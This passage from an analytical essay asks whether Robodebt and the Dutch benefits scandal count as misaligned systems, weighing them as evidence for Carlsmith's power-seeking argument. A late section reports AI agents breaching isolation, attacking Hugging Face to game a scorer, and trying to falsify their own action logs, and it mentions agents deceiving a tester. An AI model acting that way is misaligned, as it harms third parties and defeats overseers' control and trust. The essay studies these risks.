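| The law | Failed | Mixed |
| Interests of those affected | Failed | Failed |

Robodebt's software averaged people's incomes when they did not reply, as its designers intended. Whether the designers got the result they wanted depends on whether they cared if the debts were real. The scheme's stated purpose was to recover overpayments from people who had under-reported their pay, but it also billed people who had reported it correctly. It was meant to save money too, but cost more than it saved.

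The scheme broke the law by ignoring what people had earned each fortnight. The Royal Commission found other legal gaps. The letters told people that they needed to supply information, but did not invoke any legal power to demand it. The ten per cent penalty depended on a person having failed to report a change in income, which averaging could not show. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother. By January 2017 the press had reported on families who received debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide.

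The Dutch tax authority wanted a list of applications likely to be wrong, and its model produced one. Staff chose to include nationality, and officials chose to be strict about repayment. The system had mixed results against its stated purpose. Officials said they wanted to pay only people who were entitled to the benefit, and on their reading of the law, a parent who had made a small mistake was not. But they also said the model would protect parents from large bills, and the finance ministry later admitted that checks often led to such bills.

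The legal record is also mixed. The model's use of nationality was unlawful, but the courts upheld the all-or-nothing repayments that did most of the financial damage. The first parliamentary inquiry later blamed the courts for this, so a system can follow the law as judges state it and still violate principles the law should protect. The systems most clearly failed to serve the interests of the families, many of whom lost a whole year's benefit over a small error and could not find out why officials had selected them.

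Only the first row supports the critics' argument. It is the right row for judging whether officials controlled their own tools. But parliaments let agencies run such systems for a stated purpose and within the law, and a citizen could reasonably say the systems were meant to serve that purpose lawfully.

### Who knew, and what Cabinet was told

Even the first row depends on who counts as in charge. Two Australian departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services designed and ran it, while the Department of Social Services set welfare policy and decided whether a proposal complied with the law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The department's policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong.

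The warning that the proposal would need new legislation reached Morrison and Marise Payne, the human services minister, in a minute dated 12 February 2015. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the idea and work on the necessary changes.

Six days later Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told her counterpart at Human Services, Malisa Golightly, that officials could not change how they calculated income without legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission calls this Social Services' "bottom line". On 27 February Mark Withnell, a general manager who worked under Golightly, told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He also had mentions of averaging removed from the draft and a claim added that the new approach would not alter how income was assessed, but these edits did not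 change the substance of the proposal.

The expected savings were plausible only if averaging remained. They had fallen only from A$1.2 billion in the February minute to A$1.1 billion in the final version, yet Human Services did not have the staff to investigate hundreds of thousands of cases by hand.

Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee, the group of ministers that decides on spending, approved the proposal on 25 March. The document said that no legislation was required and did not mention averaging. The proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio alone in that budget, and the ministers worked mainly from summaries written by the Department of Finance.

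### The corruption findings

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who led the investigation, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled, or tried to mislead, the Ombudsman in 2017.

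Wilson left the 2014 legal warning out of her department's first reply to the Ombudsman. When his office asked again, she approved a reply which implied that Human Services had since changed its use of averaging and that the warning had concerned a different proposal. Kilgour found that Wilson knew this was misleading. Kilgour also thought Wilson had reason to fear censure for letting her department accept the scheme without proper legal advice.

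Kilgour found no corrupt conduct by the other four: Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert, a senior official at Social Services. She did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not hear the key admissions they had made to her investigation.

Kilgour's main disagreements with the Royal Commission were about what people had believed. The Commission concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead the Cabinet committee. Withnell himself testified that he had always thought automatic averaging would be unlawful without new legislation, but Kilgour thought two of his subordinates might have persuaded him otherwise by late February.

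Those subordinates honestly believed that the scheme needed no new law. They saw no difference in principle between the old practice of averaging after an investigation had failed and averaging because someone had not replied. By the time the Cabinet committee met, the two Social Services officials whom Withnell had misled had also accepted this reasoning and knew that averaging was still part of the plan. Many of those involved therefore knew about the averaging, but fewer may have known it was unlawful.

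The Royal Commission also found that Campbell had realised the proposal was misleading and had kept quiet. Kilgour thought it quite possible that Campbell had not noticed, since she had delegated Robodebt to Golightly and her department was involved in 58 proposals in that budget. The Royal Commission said Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the advice on legislation had been reversed. Kilgour thought he was entitled to treat the final proposal as his department's settled advice, and that if he had asked, the head of Social Services would probably have assured him that the scheme complied with the law.

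In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) writes that there would have been "a very different history" if Social Services had not withheld its advice that the scheme needed legislation. But the minute he signed in February reported that advice, though he did not receive the same warning in March. He also says the investigation showed that his evidence about the earlier use of averaging was not untrue. Kilgour confirmed that the older practice existed but left open whether anyone had told him about it at the time.

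When she cleared four people, she was deciding only whether they had acted dishonestly. She noted that serious maladministration is often not corrupt, and she agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme.

On this evidence, whether Robodebt did what the people in charge wanted depends on how one describes what they wanted. Officials wanted to average the incomes of people who did not reply, and they did. Those who believed that averaging was lawful presumably also wanted to raise only lawful debts, but the scheme raised unlawful ones. Cabinet approved large savings on the understanding that they required no new law and no change in how officials assessed income, but no scheme existed that would produce those savings under those conditions.

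The critics' claim is stronger for the period after January 2017, when the false debts were public knowledge and ministers still defended the scheme. People who keep a system running after learning what it does have at least accepted its results. The claim is also stronger for the Dutch repayments, because the harsh reading of the law was no secret.

### Officials as agents

Someone who thinks Robodebt was misaligned could reply that the deception was a kind of misalignment between people. Economists call the person who sets a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent, and have long studied why agents don't always do what their principals want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield apply this work to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018).

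They start from the premise that no contract can cover everything that might happen, and neither can the reward that engineers give a machine. Suppose engineers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room and do not foresee that someone will put a vase in its path. The robot will knock the vase over, because breaking it does not reduce its reward. A human worker whose contract does not mention vases would still walk round it, because law, custom and common sense fill in what the contract leaves out.

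In the Robodebt case, Golightly told Wilson that Morrison wanted to proceed without legislation, but Morrison denied ever saying so, and Kilgour believed him. She thought the idea more likely came from a general belief among senior officials that the government was wary of sending bills to a hostile Senate. If so, officials were acting on a guess about what the government wanted.

Kilgour also thought that Golightly had probably passed on Wilson's bottom line to Withnell and told him to do something about it. There was no evidence that she had told him to lie. An instruction that vague leaves the agent to decide nearly everything about how to carry it out, and a public servant should take it to mean something lawful and honest. Withnell did not act on that understanding. Kilgour added that a direct order to deceive would not have excused him, since Australian law has no general defence of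 superior orders.

The software carried out the officials' method, so the failure lay between the officials and the colleagues and ministers who relied on them. The comparison also suggests why law and custom did not fill the gaps. Kilgour found that Withnell's colleagues were profoundly ignorant of social security law and had not properly involved the department's lawyers. Many of Golightly's staff were too frightened of her to bring her unwelcome news. Kilgour concluded that the most effective safeguard would be to require a written opinion from an independent lawyer before such a proposal goes to Cabinet. Anyone supervising an AI agent has a similar reason not to rely only on the agent's account of its work.

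But the comparison is weaker when the agent is a person. The robot breaks the vase because its reward doesn't penalize breaking it. Withnell knew that his job required honesty. Kilgour's best explanation for what he did was that Golightly's demands had worn him down until he gave up insisting on integrity "in favour of a quieter life". He does not seem to have been maximizing anything. A less frightening superior might have done more to help him than a more carefully worded target.

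People can also be held responsible for what they do. Calling Withnell misaligned when an inquiry has found him corrupt would be evasive, so the critics' worry about blame seems right here. If the word covered every official who has misled a colleague or a minister, it would be too broad to be much use for predicting what machines will do. The comparison also measures the scheme by whether ministers got what they wanted. It largely leaves out welfare recipients, the people AI ethics critics care about most, because they gave nobody instructions.

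### Obedience to a bad instruction

The critics' other premise, that a system cannot be misaligned if it does what the people in charge want, can also be challenged. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), named after the film computer HAL 9000, which kills its crew in pursuit of its mission, argues that the real danger is AI "doing exactly what we ask, at scale and without mercy". It compares such systems to a genie who is asked for world peace and eliminates one side. Its real-world examples include YouTube's recommendation system and the trading algorithms behind a sudden market crash. On this view, alignment means keeping both a system's goals and its methods consistent with human values.

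The commentary mentions neither welfare scandal. The genie is a misleading comparison for Robodebt, although the software seems similar because it did exactly what officials asked, hundreds of thousands of times. The person who wished for peace did not want a massacre, so the genie failed to carry out the wisher's intention, which already counts against it under Christiano's standard. Robodebt's designers, however, intended the averaging they asked for. To call their software misaligned, one has to judge it by its stated purpose, by the law or by the interests of the people it billed.

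That is a legitimate choice, but if every tool that carries out a harmful order is misaligned, so is the printer that produces an unlawful debt notice. The word then no longer distinguishes systems that depart from their operators' intentions from systems that serve bad intentions, and the two need different remedies. Giving operators more control helps when a system is doing something they never wanted, but it can make things worse when the operators themselves are the problem.

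Obedience is more clearly a failure in someone who could have recognised that an order was wrong. A compliance officer could decline to raise a debt that made no sense. Robodebt's software could not have understood that its instructions were unlawful, so it is hard to fault it for following them. The mistake was to give it work that had depended on human judgement. But human judgement does not always prevent such failures, as Dutch officials showed when they enforced the all-or-nothing rule.

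A more capable AI might recognise an unlawful instruction, and people would then have to decide whether it should refuse. A system that refused to raise debts without evidence would have spared many of Robodebt's victims. But a system that overrules its operators whenever it thinks they are wrong is close to what writers on catastrophic risk fear, especially if its judgement is poor.

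## What the scandals can be evidence for

Someone who judges Robodebt and the Dutch scheme by their effects on the people they harmed can reasonably call both misaligned. But that only classifies the two schemes, and drawing conclusions from them about AI systems that nobody has built yet requires a further argument.

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

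likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the claim is true / its probability if the claim is false

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, then takes a simple form when one states beliefs as odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then learn of evidence that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds become 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If the evidence had been equally probable either way, they would have had no reason to change their mind. The same evidence would move someone who was already 95 per cent sure only to about 98 per cent, so even good evidence adds little confidence in a claim that hardly anyone doubts.

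A case can illustrate a claim well and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks readers to imagine that scientists have engineered chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimps live in a laboratory and design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. People find their help increasingly hard to refuse and gradually give them more influence in the world. The story helps readers see how a risky system could spread, but it is not evidence that one will, because it is hypothetical.

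Writers can use real cases in the same way. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind after organizations retire them, uses Amazon's abandoned hiring tool to make its ideas plausible. It states that the case is not definitive evidence that the effects it describes occurred at Amazon. It treats the Dutch scandal as better documented, because parliamentary inquiries and redress figures left a record others can check. But even a well-documented scandal is evidence about advanced AI only if it was more likely to happen in a world where advanced AI is dangerous.

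### Carlsmith's argument, claim by claim

The catastrophic-risk argument makes several claims, and the likelihood ratio can differ for each. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, and set the argument out as six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that can make plans, understand how power works and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power.
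2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems that people deploy will seek power on a scale that does over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

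In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5 per cent. A year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

The scandals could matter more to the middle premises of Carlsmith's argument than to the first or the sixth. A debt-recovery scheme from 2015 has no bearing on which machines engineers will be able to build by 2070, and the sixth premise is largely a value judgement. Carlsmith supports his third premise partly by arguing that goals are hard to specify and that training can give systems goals nobody chose. He also has to show that people will deploy flawed systems, that capable systems will seek power, and that the problem will grow until humans have lost control.

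Carlsmith's argument that goals are hard to specify relies on the problem with proxy targets that the boat race illustrates. He notes that people create the same problem for one another. For example, railway builders paid by the mile have a reason to lay unnecessary track. Robodebt looks like another example, because it used yearly pay as a proxy for fortnightly pay.

But the department already knew the right measure and had stopped paying to obtain it. Robodebt could easily have happened even if goals were simple to write down and only expensive to check. It is therefore good evidence that institutions will settle for cheap measures, which few people doubted, but it barely supports the claim that specifying a goal is hard for people who are trying to do it properly.

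The scandals are even weaker evidence that trained systems acquire goals nobody chose. Carlsmith illustrates this worry with a borrowed example, a program that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The program may have learned to look for green arrows, in which case it would go to the arrow even in a maze where the exit is elsewhere. Robodebt's software wasn't trained, so its likelihood ratio for this claim is 1. The Dutch model was trained, but it learned only how much weight to give to facts that staff had picked out. Such a simple scoring model would have behaved the same way whether or not advanced systems tend to acquire goals of their own.

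The scandals are most useful as evidence about deployment. Carlsmith does not expect people to deploy systems that obviously fail to do what they want, but he is more worried about systems that seem useful enough to be tempting, especially when the people who decide to use them would not suffer most of the harm from failure. He compares this to climate change, where emitters suffer little of the damage they cause. In Australia, the department stood to gain the savings, welfare recipients bore the cost of the false debts, and officials went ahead despite legal warnings. This would be very surprising if institutions could be relied on to hold back flawed systems. A likelihood ratio of 3 or more seems reasonable, at least for the claim that governments will deploy flawed systems against people with little power.

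The ratio should be smaller for the claim that institutions will deploy an AI that could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith himself points out that the incentives for safety can be strong. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and everyone involved in making a doomsday virus has a personal reason to keep it contained. The officials behind Robodebt risked nothing comparable, so an institution that is careless with poor people's debts might still be very careful with a machine that could kill its own staff.

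Carlsmith answers that a single decision to deploy may add only a little to the overall danger, and that people have often accepted a small risk of death for glory, money or victory. The scandals are not evidence for or against this answer, because nobody who approved either system was risking their own life.

Neither scandal supports the claim that capable systems will seek power. Carlsmith describes an imaginary AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. It is misaligned and may do serious harm. But it does not try to hack into more computers or stop people from removing it, so Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous than a system that would. Robodebt is at most comparable to the grid AI. Its software could not plan, and it would have produced the same debts whether or not capable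 systems tend to seek power.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the step from power-seeking to human disempowerment needs its own evidence. He accepts that power is useful for many goals. Money is useful for many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Power-seeking would lead to catastrophe only if systems wanted power so much, or cared so little about people, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. If Thorstad is right, more examples of misaligned systems would not support this step, even if everyone agreed that Robodebt was one.

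Evidence for one premise still affects the overall probability, because Carlsmith calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the premises, each given the ones before it. Suppose the overall probability is 5 per cent, and someone raises the probability of the deployment premise from 60 to 70 per cent because of the scandals, leaving the rest unchanged. The overall probability rises to about 5.8 per cent (5 × 70/60), which is a small change for two scandals of this size.

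### Does political pressure explain the harm away?

AI ethics critics could object that even this gives the technology too much attention. Once an inquiry has found that politicians wanted savings and officials were afraid to disappoint them, a faulty objective may seem to explain nothing further. In probability theory, this pattern is called "explaining away", in which one cause becomes less probable when another sufficient cause of the same event is found.

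Suppose a harm has only two possible causes. One is technical goal failure, meaning that a system has the wrong objective, and its probability is 0.2. The other is political pressure, with a probability of 0.3. The two are independent, and either is enough to produce the harm. The harm fails to occur only if both are absent, so:

probability of harm = 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44

probability of technical failure, given harm = 0.2 / 0.44 = 0.45

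Learning of the harm has more than doubled the probability of technical failure. Then an inquiry finds that there was political pressure. The pressure would have produced the harm anyway, so the harm is no longer a reason to suspect another cause, and the probability of technical failure returns to 0.2. It does not fall to zero, because both causes could have been present.

The probability of technical failure falls less if pressure does not always produce harm. If pressure produced harm only half the time, observing the harm would raise that probability to 0.63, and then learning of the pressure would lower it to 0.33.

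All of this depends on the two causes being independent. Suppose instead that they form a chain, with pressure doing harm by leading officials to choose a bad target proxy. Pressure leads to a bad proxy two times in three, nothing else leads to one, and the harm can't happen without one. The probability of a bad proxy still starts at 0.2, since 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. But learning of the pressure now raises it to 0.67, and learning of the harm raises it to 1.

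Robodebt was much closer to a causal chain. The promise of savings encouraged officials to average incomes without looking for the real figures, and the averaging produced the false debts. If officers had still had to obtain payroll records, the same pressure might have produced harsh letters and exhausted staff, but it could not have produced false debts on anything like the same scale. The explanation therefore has to include the bad measure as well as the politics described by the inquiries.

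This helps catastrophic-risk writers less than they might hope, because "technical goal failure" can mean either that a bad measure did the damage or that competent people tried to specify a goal and failed. The chain supports the first meaning. The critics' objection still applies to the second, because officials who had promised large savings had a reason to choose income averaging that was unrelated to the difficulty of specifying a goal.

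The debts in the Dutch scandal fit the original example better. The all-or-nothing reading of the law was enough to produce them, so for anyone who knows about that reading, the size of the debts is not further evidence that the model had the wrong objective. The causes were not completely independent, since the worry about fraud behind that reading also led staff to include nationality in the model. Knowing about that worry might raise the probability of a flawed model from 0.2 to, say, 0.4, but the debts would not raise it further.

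People without Dutch nationality were more likely to face a check. A strict law that applied to everyone cannot explain this discrimination, but the model's scorecards explain it and directly establish it.

### From present failures to future ones

Dung tries to learn about future systems from present ones, so his argument is a good place to test what the scandals could add. He starts from two cases, the boat race and the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. That version often confidently stated falsehoods, and users could easily get it to produce racist text. Dung argues that both systems were misaligned, identifies five features they suggest misalignment tends to have, and asks what those features imply for systems that rival or exceed humans across many domains. He acknowledges that two cases cannot settle what misalignment is like in general.

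The schemes do not easily pass Dung's first stage. He rules out incompetence in the boat race partly because racing properly would have been no harder. But obtaining a person's fortnightly pay was much harder than dividing their yearly pay by 26. Another of his reasons is that a weaker program might have behaved better. Slow officers did less damage than Robodebt's fast software, but only because they processed fewer files. The software was no better than they were at finding ways to exploit a bad measure.

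If one counts the schemes as misaligned anyway, they share Dung's five features only in part.

| Feature | Robodebt | Dutch model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to predict, sometimes hard to detect | Hard for recipients, not for officials | In part |
| Hard to remedy | Not technically | In part |
| Occurs with different training methods | Had no training | Learned from checked applications |
| Makes a system less useful | Yes, though officials expected savings | Unclear |
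| Default outcome of machine learning | Does not apply | One case cannot show it |

OpenAI's staff did not expect the boat's program to go wrong, or to do so in the way it did. Robodebt's errors were predictable, because anyone who understood averaging could work out by hand what it would do to a casual worker. The Dutch model had one fault that was harder to predict. Its indicator combining age with citizen service number had a discriminatory effect, which the government found only after the model was out of use.

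The schemes also differ from ChatGPT in how hard they were to fix. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid false and offensive answers and had strong commercial reasons to succeed, yet ChatGPT still gave them. The department could have fixed Robodebt without any new technique by going back to asking employers for records. The Dutch model was a little harder to fix, since removing nationality was not enough.

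Dung thinks misalignment could in principle appear in any system that has goals in his loose sense, whatever its training. Robodebt would extend his examples to rules that people wrote by hand, but only if one already accepts that a rule for dividing income has a goal. The scheme therefore cannot be used as evidence that such a rule has one.

Robodebt is more relevant to the question of usefulness. Dung gives two reasons why the risk from advanced systems might be low. One, he suggests, is that people have less reason to use misaligned systems because such systems are less useful. However, people can respond only to the usefulness they can see when they decide. Robodebt ended up costing more than it saved, but officials decided to use it based on a forecast.

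Dung makes a similar point about future systems, which he says might behave helpfully in order to be deployed. Robodebt suggests that a flawed system can be just as tempting to deploy when the software cannot deceive anyone but its promoters are too optimistic. This weakens one of his grounds for reassurance. The scandals have no bearing on his other ground, that more capable systems may learn more reliably from human feedback.

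The rest of Dung's argument is about what changes as systems become more capable. They get better at finding gaps between a reward and the goal behind it. They may come to understand that they are AI systems in training, and may then hide their aims until people can no longer stop them. He admits that the point about rewards does not straightforwardly apply to systems trained by other methods, and the Dutch model was one of these. The two welfare schemes alone could not support these conclusions, because neither shows what a more capable system would do differently.

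### The systems nobody hears about

Dung's fifth feature, that some misalignment is the default, is a claim about how often things go wrong. Famous failures are poor evidence for such claims. People know about Robodebt and the Dutch model because they were part of disasters, and systems that work without incident, such as software that renews driving licences, don't get the same public scrutiny.

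Suppose the world's governments run 5,000 automated systems that make or guide decisions about people. If one in 100 goes badly wrong, there will be about 50 disasters. If one in 1,000 does, there will be about five. At least two disasters are almost certain at the higher rate and 96 per cent likely at the lower one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. Knowing only that there have been two scandals therefore provides almost no evidence about which rate is right.

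To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. They would also have to look for failures that never became public. Some people repaid Robodebt debts without knowing that the method was wrong, and a smaller scheme with fewer victims might never have reached a court. *AI Debris* criticizes reporting on AI bias for describing the incidents in detail with almost no coverage of what happens inside organizations afterwards. The known failures could therefore make automation look either more or less dangerous than it is.

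The boat race has the same problem. It is famous because it is funny and easy to film. Carlsmith's other examples of programs exploiting their rewards come from a longer list of cases that people collected because they were striking. But researchers can at least repeat the boat's training many times and count how many programs leave the course.

Selection matters much less to claims about what is possible. One example, however it was chosen, is enough to show that a rich democracy with independent courts and a free press can run an unlawful debt scheme for more than four years. Selection also doesn't undermine the detailed evidence about causes. The pilot results and the legal warnings help to show how Robodebt went wrong, and they would do so equally well if someone had picked the scheme at random.

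### AI agents in 2026

By 2026 there was more direct evidence about the claims that the scandals neither support nor weaken. In July of that year, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes what two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, and a colleague from Redwood Research learned about the incident.

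About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

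Like the boat, these agents pursued a score at the expense of the task it was supposed to measure. Unlike Robodebt's software, they used a method nobody had told them to use. They also did several things that Carlsmith listed in 2021 as examples of power-seeking, including hacking and coordinating with other AI systems without permission. Some looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. This behavior is considerably more likely if capable systems tend to seek whatever access and influence would help them reach a goal, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is well above 1, whereas for Robodebt it was exactly 1.

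The incident also bears on Thorstad's argument that capable language models understand human values too well to make the crude mistakes of simple game-playing programs. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours if its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Carlsmith had already answered this kind of argument by distinguishing between understanding what people want and being motivated to do it. METR found agents that recognized the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. A model's good answer to a hypothetical question is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do when it is stuck on a task.

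But Thorstad's main objection still holds. The agents were trying to pass a test, and breaking into a company to do that is very far from seeking permanent control over humanity. The test was also about hacking, so their hacking is less surprising than it would have been if they were doing someone's accounts. And the 700 agents are not 700 separate pieces of evidence, because they were copies of a small number of models and were reading one another's messages.

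Blaming OpenAI for failing to isolate the agents properly does not explain the incident away. That kind of explanation worked for the Dutch debts, but poor isolation was not enough to cause an attack. The attack also needed agents disposed to exploit the poor isolation, so finding that isolation was poor gives no reason to doubt that the agents had that disposition.

It is less clear where that disposition came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Until someone answers these questions, the incident is better evidence that agents will act outside their authority than that training gave them a goal of their own. METR's inquiry was also limited, since its investigators spent six days at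 OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, these were not important to its conclusions.

Other tests make it harder to dismiss the episode as a quirk of one company's training. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found agents from both companies taking unauthorized actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. By the end of September, METR's president had testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

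Incidents like these also come to public attention because something went wrong. But testers know how many agents they ran, so they can report how often the agents misbehaved as well as the worst thing any agent did. Tests are therefore far better than scandals for estimating how common a behaviour is.

Laboratory tests are less useful than the scandals for studying how institutions decide whether to use a system. A developer that finds an agent misbehaving in a test can still decide not to release it. No test can show whether an institution would use a flawed system anyway, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

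## What the slow correction of both schemes shows

Before Robodebt began, government lawyers in Australia doubted that it was lawful, yet it ran for more than four years. In the Netherlands, a lawyer inside the tax authority wrote in March 2017 that wrongly accused parents deserved compensation, but the cabinet did not resign until almost four years later. These delays matter to catastrophic-risk writers whether or not either system was misaligned, because a warning shot is useful only if people act on it in time.

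### Robodebt, 2014 to 2020

| Date | Event | Time since first warning |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services warn that averaging may conflict with the law | – |
| July 2015 | Staff start averaging without first asking employers for records | Over 6 months |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members reject debts based on averaging | Over 2 years |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports | About 2 years 4 months |
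| February 2019 | Victoria Legal Aid announces a Federal Court challenge | About 4 years 2 months |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged data alone cannot support a debt | About 4 years 9 months |
| November 2019 | The government stops averaging and concedes the *Amato* case | About 5 years |
| May 2020 | The government promises refunds | About 5 years 5 months |

The first warning had little effect because the proposal Cabinet approved left it out. The expected savings then went into the budget. According to The Mandarin's *Robodebt, algorithmic accountability and the law of averages*, the government gave the Department of Human Services A$204.9 million to detect and deter fraud and non-compliance, and expected net savings of A$1.5 billion over four years. After that, a minister who wanted to stop the scheme would have had to find that money elsewhere. In the 2018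 budget, a year after the Ombudsman's report, the government extended the data-matching to 2021, hoping to collect another A$373 million. By September 2019 it had spent A$606 million to recover A$785 million. The government then had little financial reason to continue, but every new debt had increased the refunds it would owe if it admitted the mistake.

Recipients could not easily correct the error because they had to "prosecute their innocence", as Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) put it in a case study of the scheme. Schneider adds, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, that Centrelink refused to review some debts without payslips or bank statements, and that some people felt pressured to borrow or withdraw retirement savings early to pay. When someone paid, the department received the money and had no reason to check the debt again.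 A Senate committee that examined the scheme in 2017 called this a conflict of interest, since the department recouped more money when people struggled to prove their earnings. The committee recommended suspending the scheme until the department had made it fair, but the government did not have to comply.

Some people appealed and won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat part-time on the federal tribunal for nearly forty years, played a key part in ruling averaging unlawful. But the tribunal did not normally publish its first-level rulings in welfare cases, so other people with averaged debts could not read them. Each ruling also settled only one person's debt, so the department could cancel that debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to a level where a public decision might have settled whether averaging was lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office has remained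 concerned enough about whether agencies learn from losing such cases to devote a report to it, *Learning from merits review*.

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 was public, but it treated the scheme as something to repair. It recommended reassessing debts, writing clearer letters, telling people that averaging might be less accurate, and evaluating the scheme fully before expanding it. These changes would have helped recipients, but they did not require the department to give up averaging. The Ombudsman's office did not have the facts about the 2014 legal advice because a senior official had misled it.

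A Federal Court case was harder for the government to contain than a tribunal ruling, because the proceedings were public and concerned the lawfulness of averaging itself. In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government agreed to orders declaring that its averaging had no legal basis. It did so about 31 months after the Ombudsman's report but only two months after the Solicitor-General's advice.

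Even then, the department kept collecting some of the debts. According to ZDNet's *Ombudsman report shows Centrelink's data-matching tool was mostly a waste of time*, staff went through them one by one and froze a debt only after finding that it relied on averaging. For some months, the agency therefore kept recovering money on many debts it knew were likely to be unlawful. The Ombudsman thought it should have frozen all the debts before checking them. Services Australia replied that its debt system could not easily separate these debts from others the same person owed.

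### The Netherlands, 2017 to 2021

| Date | Event | Time since first warning |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, writes an internal memo | – |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman reports | 5 months |
| October 2019 | The highest administrative court changes its reading of the law | 2 years 7 months |
| November 2019 | Toeslagen retires the risk classification model | 2 years 8 months |
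| October 2020 | The government releases Palmen's memo | 3 years 7 months |
| December 2020 | The first parliamentary inquiry reports | 3 years 9 months |
| January 2021 | The cabinet resigns | 3 years 10 months |

Counting from 2017 understates the Dutch delay, since the earliest cases date from about 2005 and parents had been objecting for years. But in 2017 the tax authority received Palmen's memo, a warning it could not dismiss as ignorance of its rules. She called its treatment of the parents "reprehensible" and recommended that it compensate them. Her colleagues ignored the memo, and because it was internal, parents could not use it in court. The National Ombudsman published his criticism of how officials had stopped 232 families' benefits, but he could only make recommendations.

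In Australia the threat of a court ruling helped to end the scheme, whereas in the Netherlands the courts were one of the obstacles to correction. Parents who contested an all-or-nothing repayment could expect to lose, because the highest administrative court had repeatedly sided with the tax authority. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and decided that officials could consider whether a repayment was proportionate, although parliament had not changed the law. Journalists and a few members of parliament, including Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, kept pressing for documents until the wider affair came out.

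The two warnings of 2017 were about group investigations and repayments, not about the model. The Dutch timeline therefore mostly shows how long a government took to correct a harsh policy. The clearest official warning about the model was the data protection authority's finding of discrimination, published in July 2020, when the model was already out of use. Until then, parents could hardly object to the model because they could not see their scores.

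Repairing the harm took longer than stopping it. In January 2025 an emergency committee estimated that compensating the parents would take another 15 to 20 years under the government's current approach. The government completed its full assessments of recognized parents by 2026, still more than five years after the cabinet fell. By then Palmen had become the minister responsible for redress.

### If institutions ignore warnings

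Writers on catastrophic risk could draw a discouraging lesson from these dates. Both governments continued their schemes for more than two years after official watchdogs published reports, despite open courts and a free press. The people who had the information lacked the power to stop the schemes, and those in charge had reasons to carry on. If a future AI system does limited but serious damage while saving its owners money, the owners may likewise treat the damage as a set of complaints to manage, in which case the warning shot would change little, although outsiders would learn a great deal from it.

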